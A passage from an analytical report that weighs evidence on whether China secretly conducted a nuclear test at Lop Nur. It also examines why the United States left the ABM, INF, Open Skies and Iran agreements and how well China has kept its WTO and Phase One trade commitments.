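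Floyd's statements mean that something small happened near the test site at the time the Americans named, and that the system was not built to identify it. They therefore do not clear China.

The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal from the region at the same minute. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can be a sign of an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station has recorded it. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found nothing conclusive in satellite images and no seismic event at the site in geological databases. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake occurred that day, but about 200 kilometres away.

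No one has announced detecting the radioactive particles or gases that would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. For this reason, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), by the Japanese think tank JIIA, found it unclear why the United States was so confident. The lack of a reported detection is weak evidence in China's favour, because a deep, well-sealed explosion may release very little. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the US charge when the Polish institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

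The case for a test is strongest in the German analysis. The State Department, according to SWP, estimates from the seismic data that the explosion had a yield of 10 tons. Decoupling in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of perhaps 20 to 40, so a decoupled explosion that looked like 10 tons would really have been

10 × 20 = 200 tons to 10 × 40 = 400 tons.

SWP argues that the blast was too large to have come from the conventional explosives used in permitted experiments, which suggests a nuclear explosion. It attributes the second signal, twelve seconds later, to the cavity collapsing. SWP considers the evidence inconclusive but says Germany should take the charge seriously.

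This reasoning has two problems. The figure of 200 to 400 tons assumes the decoupling that the United States alleges, so it cannot be evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Without decoupling, the signal corresponds to about 10 tons, which ordinary explosives could produce. SWP also rules out a natural earthquake, which NORSAR's seismologists would not do.

The second problem is that the published locations do not support the collapsing-cavity theory. A cavity collapses where the explosion was, but the coordinates that Floyd gave put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart. The theory could still be right if the coordinates are badly off, which is possible because location errors for such faint signals can be large.

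The size of the explosion also affects how much China could have gained. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, concluded that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. It also noted that a tester could not be sure beforehand how well decoupling would work. China has a reason to want more data, because it has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

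### China's denial and the American interest

On the day DiNanno made the charge, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address it but complained that the United States was hyping up a Chinese nuclear threat, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). The foreign ministry explicitly denied the charge on 11 February, calling it "completely groundless" and saying that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) stated that China had always kept its moratorium and had done nothing contrary to the test ban treaty. The ministry added that China had been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget since 2020 and had always paid in full and on time.

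None of this explains the seismic events. China could have made it easier to check whether it had tested, although a government can hardly prove that it did not set off a small explosion six years ago. Yeaw says that China refused to let seismic stations operate as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to Nevada, according to SWP. Refusing access does not prove that China tested, because it may have other secrets at Lop Nur, but it weakens any complaint by China that its accuser has no evidence.

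China's charge that the allegation is a pretext for American testing also has some basis. Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", three months before his officials made the allegation public. His energy secretary soon played the announcement down, but DiNanno mentioned it immediately before he accused China. Yeaw has since argued that suspected Chinese testing justifies American preparations to test, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. A motive to justify testing does not show that the allegation is false, because American officials would have the same reason to publicise a real test as to exaggerate an ambiguous one.

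The United States says it has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992. If it resumed testing openly, it would be abandoning a political commitment. If China tested in 2020, as the United States alleges, it secretly broke the same kind of commitment while assuring others that it was keeping it, and probably also breached its duty as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That would be among the best examples of Chinese cheating in arms control, but the public evidence does not yet establish that China tested.

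The treaty allows inspections that could investigate small explosions, but only once it is in force. Meanwhile, the two governments have been holding confidential talks on the suspected tests, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The United States has proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, and another round of talks is due in October.

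### How far a rival's report can serve as evidence

In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows nuclear weapons, published *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, which criticised that year's report for offering little evidence to support its charges. The federation noted that the report appeared while the Trump administration was dismantling American arms control commitments, so the administration had a use for evidence that other countries had broken theirs.

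The department also assesses its own country's compliance in the report. In the 2025 edition, it states that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. It adds that where another country has raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States has reviewed the matter "to confirm" that its actions were in compliance. A review meant to confirm compliance is a poor test of it, and the United States itself decides which concerns are legitimate. The department's statement should not be accepted as evidence of compliance any more than a similar one from China's foreign ministry would be.

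The accusations against other states deserve somewhat more weight. Several agencies have to agree on them, and the two-grade system lets officials express doubt, as they have done. They wrote that the evidence did not support a finding that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, and that they lacked the information to decide whether China had dismantled its old biological weapons programme. A government has a strong incentive to accuse a rival, so it is informative when it declines to make a formal charge.

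American accusations of this kind have a mixed record. The US government reported Soviet violations of the BWC in January 1984, and Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. But before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials said with great confidence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and American inspectors later found none.

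An unclassified report is good evidence of what the US government is willing to allege and how sure it claims to be. It is good evidence of what China did only to the extent that others can check it. The Lop Nur charge can be partly checked, because instruments outside American control recorded two events at the stated time, though not their cause. For the alleged weapons plants in Beijing and Lingbao, the department has published two place names, and the BWC gives no international inspector the right to visit the sites.

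## Why did the United States leave the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal?

The United States left these agreements openly, so there is little dispute about what it did or when. People still disagree about why it left and how much harm followed. The table also covers the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020, and New START, which it did not leave.

| Agreement | Legal status | How US participation ended | Notice | Was China a party? |
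|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ratified treaty | Withdrawal, 13 June 2002 | Six months | No |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ratified treaty | Suspension, then withdrawal, 2 August 2019 | Six months | No |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | Announcement, 8 May 2018 | None | Yes |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Ratified treaty | Withdrawal, 22 November 2020 | Six months | No |
| New START (2010) | Ratified treaty | Expiry, 5 February 2026 | Not needed | No |

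### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Washington and Moscow reasoned that if neither could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more to overcome the other's defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as published by FAS, banned nationwide defences and allowed each side to defend only its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per side. Both sides also promised not to develop or test interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

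President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The American note to Russia, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited two "extraordinary events": states and terrorist groups were acquiring or seeking weapons of mass destruction, which some had shown they would use, and several states were developing long-range missiles. The United States concluded that it had to defend its whole territory, which the treaty forbade.

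The note alluded to the attacks of 11 September, but the administration had turned against the treaty months earlier. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) contains the recollections of two officials who worked on the exit, Robert Joseph and John Rood. Joseph said that within days of Bush's inauguration the White House sent out talking points describing the treaty as a relic of the Cold War. Rood recalled that in the spring of 2001 the official phrase, to "move beyond" the treaty, could still have meant amending it. As late as November, Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to stay in the treaty.

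Russia says it was willing to amend the ABM Treaty. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Putin said at the time that the Americans would discuss only how to withdraw jointly. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld conceded that he had spent most of the year looking for a basis for joint withdrawal.

The administration wanted to leave the ABM Treaty but kept to it until the withdrawal took effect, which counts in the United States' favour. In July 2001 a Pentagon review found that planned missile defence tests might break the treaty. Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, then said publicly that the United States would not violate it, and Wolfowitz said the Pentagon would postpone or change a test if necessary, according to a chronology by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

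Some critics questioned whether the United States needed to leave the ABM Treaty. Senator Joe Biden doubted that the threats Bush cited jeopardised the country's supreme interests, though he admitted that this was a "nice legal argument" that would not stop the president. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, makes a more practical objection. The United States has deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty would have allowed up to 100 around its missile silos in North Dakota, which Acton thinks would have worked about as well. By 2021 the deployed system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests, none of them against a missile as fast as one flying from North Korea to the lower 48 states.

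Acton is persuasive on the number of interceptors but doesn't address the ABM Treaty's other limits. The treaty banned any defence of the national territory, wherever the interceptors were based, and it also banned the tests of sea-based interceptors that the Pentagon wanted to run. Amendments might have allowed both, so the failure to pursue Russia's offer is the better criticism.

### Did leaving the ABM Treaty start an arms race?

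In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the US exit from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defences. In May 2002 he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

Michaela Dodge, who co-wrote the essay against AI arms control, thinks this refutes the critics who predicted an arms race. In *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming* (2020), she adds that limits on defences had never restrained Moscow. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972, when the ABM Treaty took effect, to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

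The stockpile figures are hard to reconcile with the theory behind the treaty. The Moscow Treaty is weaker evidence because both governments already wanted smaller arsenals. Bush had announced the American cuts a month before he gave notice of withdrawal, and Putin proposed a range of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads on the day of the notice. Dodge also leaves out that Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, one day after the ABM Treaty ended. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it had never entered into force. Russia cited the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the American failure to complete ratification of START II.

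Acton blames the US exit from the ABM Treaty for a later generation of Russian weapons. In 2018 Putin unveiled an intercontinental hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said they were a response to the treaty's end. Acton thinks the dates support Putin's claim, since Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, roughly two years after the exit. But that is very little time to develop such a weapon, so Russian engineers had probably started while the treaty was still in force.

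China had more to lose than Russia, because even a modest American missile defence could threaten its small arsenal, but it reacted more mildly. Its foreign ministry called the plan to withdraw "regrettable" and "worrisome", according to Voice of America's *China Expresses Concern Over US ABM Treaty Withdrawal*. Gill, in *Can China's Tolerance Last?*, attributed the restraint largely to diplomacy. Bush telephoned President Jiang Zemin a few hours before the announcement, and Powell said repeatedly that the defences were meant to stop missiles from rogue states.

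Gill nevertheless expected China to replace its fixed, liquid-fuelled missiles with mobile, solid-fuelled ones, to put missiles on submarines, and perhaps to fit several warheads to each missile. According to the Acronym Institute, Biden predicted that the exit would lead China to build a "considerably larger" arsenal than it otherwise would. China has since done all of these things, but Gill described the modernisation as already under way in 2002.

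The timing also makes it hard to blame the ABM Treaty exit for China's recent nuclear expansion. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, eighteen years after the exit, and above 600 by mid-2024. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that US intelligence now alleges China has loaded missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. American missile defences improved gradually over those years, so a delayed reaction is possible. Carnegie Endowment (2020) found it unclear how much missile defence had added to China's anxiety about its deterrent. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that experts were still divided over whether China was responding to American weapons or pursuing revisionist aims. The exit probably gave Chinese planners one more reason to build, but nobody has separated its effect from that of their other reasons.

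### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. The two states destroyed more than 2,500 missiles, according to an August 2019 assessment from Rice University's Baker Institute. Mutual inspections ended in 2001.

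According to *The INF Treaty* (Brookes, 2019), American officials began to suspect in about 2008 that a Russian missile violated the treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later known as the 9M729. By 2017 Russia had reportedly deployed at least one battalion, with four launchers and six missiles per launcher.

Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the charge in November 2018. He said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia admitted the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

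The public had to rely on American intelligence for much of the evidence that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, as it did for the alleged Chinese nuclear test. In Russia's case, however, NATO's members unanimously declared a violation.

Russia made its own charges, mainly about Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence site in Romania, with another planned in Poland. It said the launchers there could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which would have been illegal on land. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family, so Brookes's view that the charge was hypothetical and meant as a distraction is too dismissive. The Pentagon replied that the site in Romania was not equipped to fire Tomahawks, and no public evidence shows that it ever held one. By the American grades, Russia had grounds for a compliance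 concern, but the United States had a much stronger case that Russia had committed a violation.

On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, under the treaty's "supreme interests" clause. It also suspended its obligations immediately, saying Russia had committed a material breach, and Russia suspended its own in return. Neither side was observing the treaty during those six months, so the notice period delayed the end of the treaty's limits by much less than the clause suggests.

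### How much did China's missiles weigh?

China never joined the INF Treaty, and by 2017 it had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that 95% of them would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. The United States had no comparable land-based missiles.

It is doubtful that the United States needed the land-based missiles that the INF Treaty banned. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that the military could meet all its requirements under the treaty, because ships and aircraft could strike targets at the same ranges. A commentary from ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US–China relations, uses his testimony to argue that China was only a pretext for leaving. But commanders can have good reasons to want a weapon they don't strictly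 need, and land-based missiles would free ships and aircraft for other work.

The Baker Institute considered China just as important as Russia's breach in the decision to leave the INF Treaty. Trump said he would not keep to the agreement while Russia and China were both building the weapons it banned. The Obama administration knew of the Russian violation and stayed in, which also suggests that something besides Russia had changed by 2018. Competition with China was therefore probably much of the motive for leaving, although Russia's conduct provided the legal grounds.

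The Baker Institute mainly criticized the administration's planning, because no ally had agreed even tentatively to host the new missiles. Without such an agreement, it argued, the withdrawal looked symbolic. ICAS's prediction that virtually no Asian ally would accept the missiles proved too pessimistic when the US Army sent a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines in April 2024. China's government now complains about such deployments, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

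### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a July 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers want, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. It also accepted intrusive inspections. In return, the others lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

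The State Department told Congress that the Iran deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, that nobody had signed it, and that it rested on political commitments. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and called on all states to support it. Lawyers disagree about whether that call created a legal duty. Even if leaving the deal broke no law, it was hard to reconcile with the US vote for the resolution.

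Trump ended American participation in the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The deal had no withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice, though companies got 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran before sanctions returned. The United States did not use the deal's procedure for complaints about non-compliance.

The United States would have had trouble proving a complaint that Iran had broken the nuclear deal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors, twice in 2016, but corrected this each time. Trump's own administration certified Iranian compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

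The United States objected mostly to what the Iran nuclear deal left out. The main limits would expire, and the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. A week before the United States left, Israel published documents from a secret Iranian archive. They showed that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons research, but most of that work dated from before 2004, and the documents did not show that Iran was breaking the limits set in 2015.

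The administration said pressure would bring Iran back to negotiate a better deal. Even *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021), an account sympathetic to the administration from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, reported that Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, had shortened. It had been seven to twelve months under the deal and was about three and a half months by November 2020. FDD called for patience because the toughest sanctions had been back for only 20 months.

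The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal did not lead to a better one. Iran kept to the limits for about a year afterward, then began openly exceeding them in July 2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms enriched to that level. That month Israel attacked Iran, and American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran chose to exceed the limits, and it might not have kept them until they expired even if the United States had stayed, but it was much further from a bomb while the deal lasted.

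The end of the deal also tested its enforcement mechanism. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant could report serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China and Russia could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to trigger this "snapback" in 2020, but most Council members said that a state that had left the deal could no longer invoke it. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China and Russia refused to recognise them, arguing that the three European states had themselves failed to honour the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure.

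Talks on a new agreement resumed in early 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, while the talks were still under way.

Judged by the same standards as the other exits, the withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal counts most heavily against the United States. The United States gave the other governments no notice, and it left even though inspectors and its own officials had found that Iran was complying. In its defence, it did not cheat, and its commitments under the deal were never legally binding.

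### Open Skies and New START

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, including over Kaliningrad, and left six months later. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies approved, calling the treaty a substitute for real transparency. European allies agreed that Russia was at fault but regretted the exit, because many of them have few satellites and used the flights to watch Russian forces. Russia left the following year.

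New START, by contrast, expired on 5 February 2026 without either the United States or Russia having withdrawn. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

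A state that lets an agreement expire has at least kept its promise about how long the agreement would last, though it may disappoint a partner that hoped for an extension. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump said when the treaty ended that he preferred to negotiate a better one. The expiry of the first START treaty did less damage. It lapsed on 5 December 2009, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, and the United States and Russia signed New START four months later.

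### The agreements that lasted

A list of exits alone understates how reliable the United States has been. It remains in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1972 agreement with Moscow on preventing incidents between warships at sea. It made the cuts required by START and New START on time. China is also a party to the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has seen the United States stay in shared treaties for decades.

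Some of these agreements were easy to keep, since few American officials have wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit or test them in the atmosphere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more demanding because it obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, and many non-nuclear members think that neither the United States nor China has done so.

The ABM Treaty is a better test, because American governments found it burdensome for years. Joseph complained that three of the last four presidents to serve under it had wanted relief, and that it still took until 2002 to get out. Allies, Congress or the State Department always had some argument against leaving. The United States even stayed in while the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, a violation Moscow admitted in 1989. The inertia Joseph complained about might reassure a treaty partner.

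### What China could learn from each exit

China could learn from the ABM exit that the United States gives notice and follows the rules until the notice expires. China had only informal assurances that American defences would not be aimed at it. According to Dodge, every administration from 2001 to 2020 said that it would not seek defences that undermined the Russian or Chinese deterrent. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Trump launched in 2025, has put those assurances in doubt. Air University (2025), a US Air Force institution, reports that Chinese experts fear American missile defence is shifting from rogue states to large nuclear powers. If they are right, the assurances to China lasted a little over twenty years, less time than the treaty did.

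Air University adds that Chinese critics don't acknowledge China's part in this, including its rapid missile build-up and its reluctance to join arms control talks. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, doesn't acknowledge it either. In a passage that China Daily carried, the government says that "a certain country" damaged strategic trust by leaving the ABM and INF treaties. China had no obligations under either treaty and benefited from both, since they restrained two stronger powers.

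China learned more about American intentions than about American honesty from the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Zhao (2018), in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, wrote that Chinese leaders saw the withdrawal as a sign that the United States was fully committed to strategic competition with them. He often heard in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had both spent years secretly preparing to leave. That is unfair to the United States, which spent more than five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. China could more reasonably conclude that the United States will not keep to a two-party limit for long if a rival outside the treaty is free to build. That risk would be smaller in an agreement that included China, though it would return if a third country began to catch up.

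Of the three agreements, China was a party only to the Iran nuclear deal, so only that exit showed it how the United States treats an agreement they had both joined. The Chinese government's public response was restrained. Its white paper published the year after the exit said that the Iranian nuclear issue had "taken an unexpected turn", according to FAS's *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*. In September 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese shipping companies, including two subsidiaries of the state-owned group COSCO, for carrying Iranian oil. The deal had been meant to free that trade from such penalties, and China had kept its own commitments under it.

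The Iran deal also offers Washington evidence about China. In 2015 China voted for a snapback procedure that it could not veto. When the Europeans used it ten years later, the only time China has faced such a procedure, China refused to accept the result. Its legal objections may be sincere, and the American exit began the deal's collapse. But the refusal still matters because an AI agreement might well need a similar procedure.

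## Has China kept its trade commitments?

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China cheats comes from trade. Trade is a good area for testing the charge because China's trade promises are long and detailed, and its partners have had more than twenty years to compare them with customs data and published regulations.

### What China promised in 2001

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules for most international trade and hears disputes between its members. China joined on 11 December 2001. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates American trade deals, brings American cases at the WTO, and reports to Congress on China's compliance. USTR's *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance* gives 11 December 2006 as the deadline for China to phase in its key commitments.

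Outsiders could easily check some of these promises because they set specific tariff rates and deadlines. China agreed to cap its tariffs on thousands of products, to abolish export taxes on all but a short list of goods, and to let foreign companies import and export without going through a state trading firm. It also agreed to open banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign companies in stages. China's government says it had made all the promised tariff cuts by 2010, bringing the average tariff down from 15.3% to 9.8%.

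Other promises were much harder to check. China promised that its state-owned companies would buy and sell on commercial grounds, and that officials would not make foreign investors hand over technology in return for permission to operate. A regulation that demands a technology transfer is there for anyone to read, but it is much harder to prove that an official hinted at one in a meeting, particularly if the company fears for its business in China and keeps quiet. The rules on subsidies fall somewhere in between. China clearly promised to end subsidies that depended on exporting or on buying Chinese goods, but a cheap loan from a state bank may leave no obvious trace. An August 2026 USTR notice in the Federal Register asking for comments on China's compliance also lists judicial review and the uniform administration of laws, where compliance is a matter of degree.

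The terms on which China joined the WTO in 2001 did not require it to give up state-owned companies or industrial plans, yet much of the American disappointment since then is about those two things.

### The American verdict and the Chinese reply

The latest American assessment, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), covers familiar complaints about industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, technology transfer, subsidies and excess capacity. When the previous edition came out, Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, said that after 23 years of WTO membership China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach to the economy and trade" (USTR, 2025). Another edition, as summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, called China's compliance record "poor" and its economic system "predatory", and accused China of "violating,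 disregarding and evading" WTO rules.

Those three verbs describe quite different conduct. Violating a rule breaks a promise, but evading one may mean doing something the rule failed to forbid. USTR also litigates against China, so its reports are best read as the complainant's side of the case.

China rejects USTR's entire assessment. In early 2024 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) called that year's report groundless and said that China had "fulfilled its promises to the WTO", according to South China Morning Post's *China slams US ‘smear tactics’ in WTO assessment*. Since 2023 the ministry has published its own annual reports on American compliance, accusing the United States of trade bullying and of undermining the multilateral trading system. China has lost many WTO cases, so its blanket claim of compliance is no more credible than USTR's blanket condemnation.

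### What China does when it loses

When a WTO member complains about another member's trade measure, the two sides first hold consultations. If these fail, a panel of trade experts decides whether the measure breaks the rules. A member found in breach gets time to correct the measure. If the complainant thinks the correction is inadequate, it can ask a compliance panel for a second ruling.

Lester and Zhu (2018), in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*, followed every dispute from China's accession to March 2018. Both then worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that favours free trade and has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. They found 26 disputes (several countries sometimes complained about the same measure). Twelve had gone to a ruling, ten had ended without one, and four were pending. China lost at least part of all twelve, and their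 case notes give these outcomes:

| What happened | Subject of the dispute | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| China ended or corrected the measure after the ruling | Car parts, intellectual property, raw materials, X-ray equipment, rare earths, steel tubes | 6 |
| The measure ended before the WTO adopted the ruling | Cars | 1 |
| A compliance panel rejected China's correction, and the duties had ended by early 2018 | Electrical steel, chicken | 2 |
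| China complied in part, or the complainant disputed its compliance | Films and publications, electronic payments | 2 |
| China was still reconsidering the measure | Wood pulp | 1 |

China did not simply refuse to act on the ruling in any of the twelve disputes that produced one. In seven of the ten disputes that ended without a ruling, it withdrew the measure or its main provisions. In an eighth, over financial news services, it replaced the regulator but left one discriminatory document partly in force. The complainants stopped pursuing the other two.

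This is a fairly good record, better than Dodge and Hochberg's claim about China blocking enforcement would suggest, but compliance often came late. In 2011 the United States complained about China's duties on American chicken, and China removed them only in February 2018, after losing twice. The WTO does not normally make the loser pay for the harm done in the meantime, so a country can protect an industry for years and then comply. Half of the twelve cases concerned duties like those on chicken, which governments impose on imports they consider subsidised or unfairly cheap.

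The count also covers only the disputes that other governments chose to bring, and lawyers would rather challenge a written rule than an unwritten practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), some experts think most of the Chinese practices that worry the US government are too pervasive for case-by-case litigation, and some of these practices fall in grey areas of WTO rules or outside them. China's good record in these cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it keeps its vaguer promises.

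### Compliance on paper

In its report for 2021, USTR said that the United States had brought 27 cases against China and won every one that was decided. It said that China typically responded to these rulings by changing the practice at issue but keeping the policy behind it. It also said that China had made broad promises of reform in bilateral talks and repeatedly failed to follow through.

The best illustration is a dispute over bank cards. In 2010 the United States complained that China was keeping foreign companies out of processing card payments, which UnionPay, a state-controlled network, dominated. In August 2012 the WTO adopted a ruling that China had broken its market access commitments and, for certain transactions, had discriminated against foreign suppliers.

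In mid-2013 China repealed several documents that promoted UnionPay and dropped a requirement about transactions in Hong Kong and Macau. But foreign payment networks still needed a licence, and according to Lester and Zhu, China did not issue the licensing regulations until 2016 or accept applications until June 2017. By March 2018 several companies had applied, but none had a licence.

In the Phase One trade deal of 2020, China promised to consider applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, but did not promise to approve them. American Express's joint venture got its licence that June, almost eight years after the ruling, and Mastercard's followed in November 2023. By then Chinese consumers were mostly paying with their phones. USTR's latest report still has a section on electronic payments.

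China hid none of this, and the United States could see at every stage that American companies had no licences, so the case is closer to an open breach than to a secret violation. Yet for years China could say it had repealed the offending rules while UnionPay's competitors remained out of the market, and the delay gave UnionPay most of the benefit of the old rules.

China's restrictions on mineral exports also fit USTR's charge, but in a different way. China removed its export restrictions on certain raw materials by the end of 2012, after a ruling against them, and ended its quotas and duties on rare earth exports by May 2015, after another ruling. In 2016 the United States and the European Union complained about export duties and other restrictions on eleven more materials, including cobalt, graphite and tin. If they were right, China had obeyed each ruling only for the minerals named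 in it, although its promise on export duties covered nearly all goods.

Rulings against China did bring real relief to car-parts makers and foreign buyers of rare earths. In other cases China complied only on paper, which seems most likely where officials can keep a foreign company waiting without writing down a reason.

### The Phase One purchases

By 2019 the two countries were in a trade war. The United States had put extra tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and China had retaliated with tariffs on about $110 billion of American goods. On 15 January 2020 they signed the Phase One agreement, which left most of those tariffs in place. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The promised increase consisted of $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9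 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

China fell far short of its purchase commitment, buying about 57% of the total, or 60% for goods alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. A widely cited early 2022 count by Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, also found 57%. Bown concluded that China had bought none of the additional $200 billion.

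The two statements sound contradictory, but the 57% refers to everything China had promised to buy, including what it was already buying in 2017. Bown put that total at $502.4 billion over two years:

502.4 − 200 = $302.4 billion, the amount if purchases had stayed at the 2017 level

0.57 × 502.4 ≈ $286 billion, the amount China bought

So China bought about $16 billion less than if it had promised nothing and carried on as in 2017.

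The pandemic may partly explain the shortfall in the first year. China locked down Wuhan eight days after the signing, and travel, a large part of American services exports, collapsed. Boeing's best-selling airliner was also grounded for most of 2020. But weak demand cannot explain the second year, because China's imports from the whole world grew by about 30% in dollar terms in 2021. The Congressional Research Service attributes the shortfall partly to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, which was a choice. It also notes that China hurried empty shipping containers home from American ports, which may have kept some US exporters from filling them.

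The case for blaming the agreement's design is stronger. American negotiators demanded that China greatly increase its purchases within two years, while both countries kept most of their tariffs on each other's goods. The agreement also said that purchases would follow market prices and commercial considerations, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed total. Private Chinese importers had promised nothing and had little reason to pay more for American goods. Still, China's government agreed to the total, and it controls companies that buy a great deal of grain, oil and gas.

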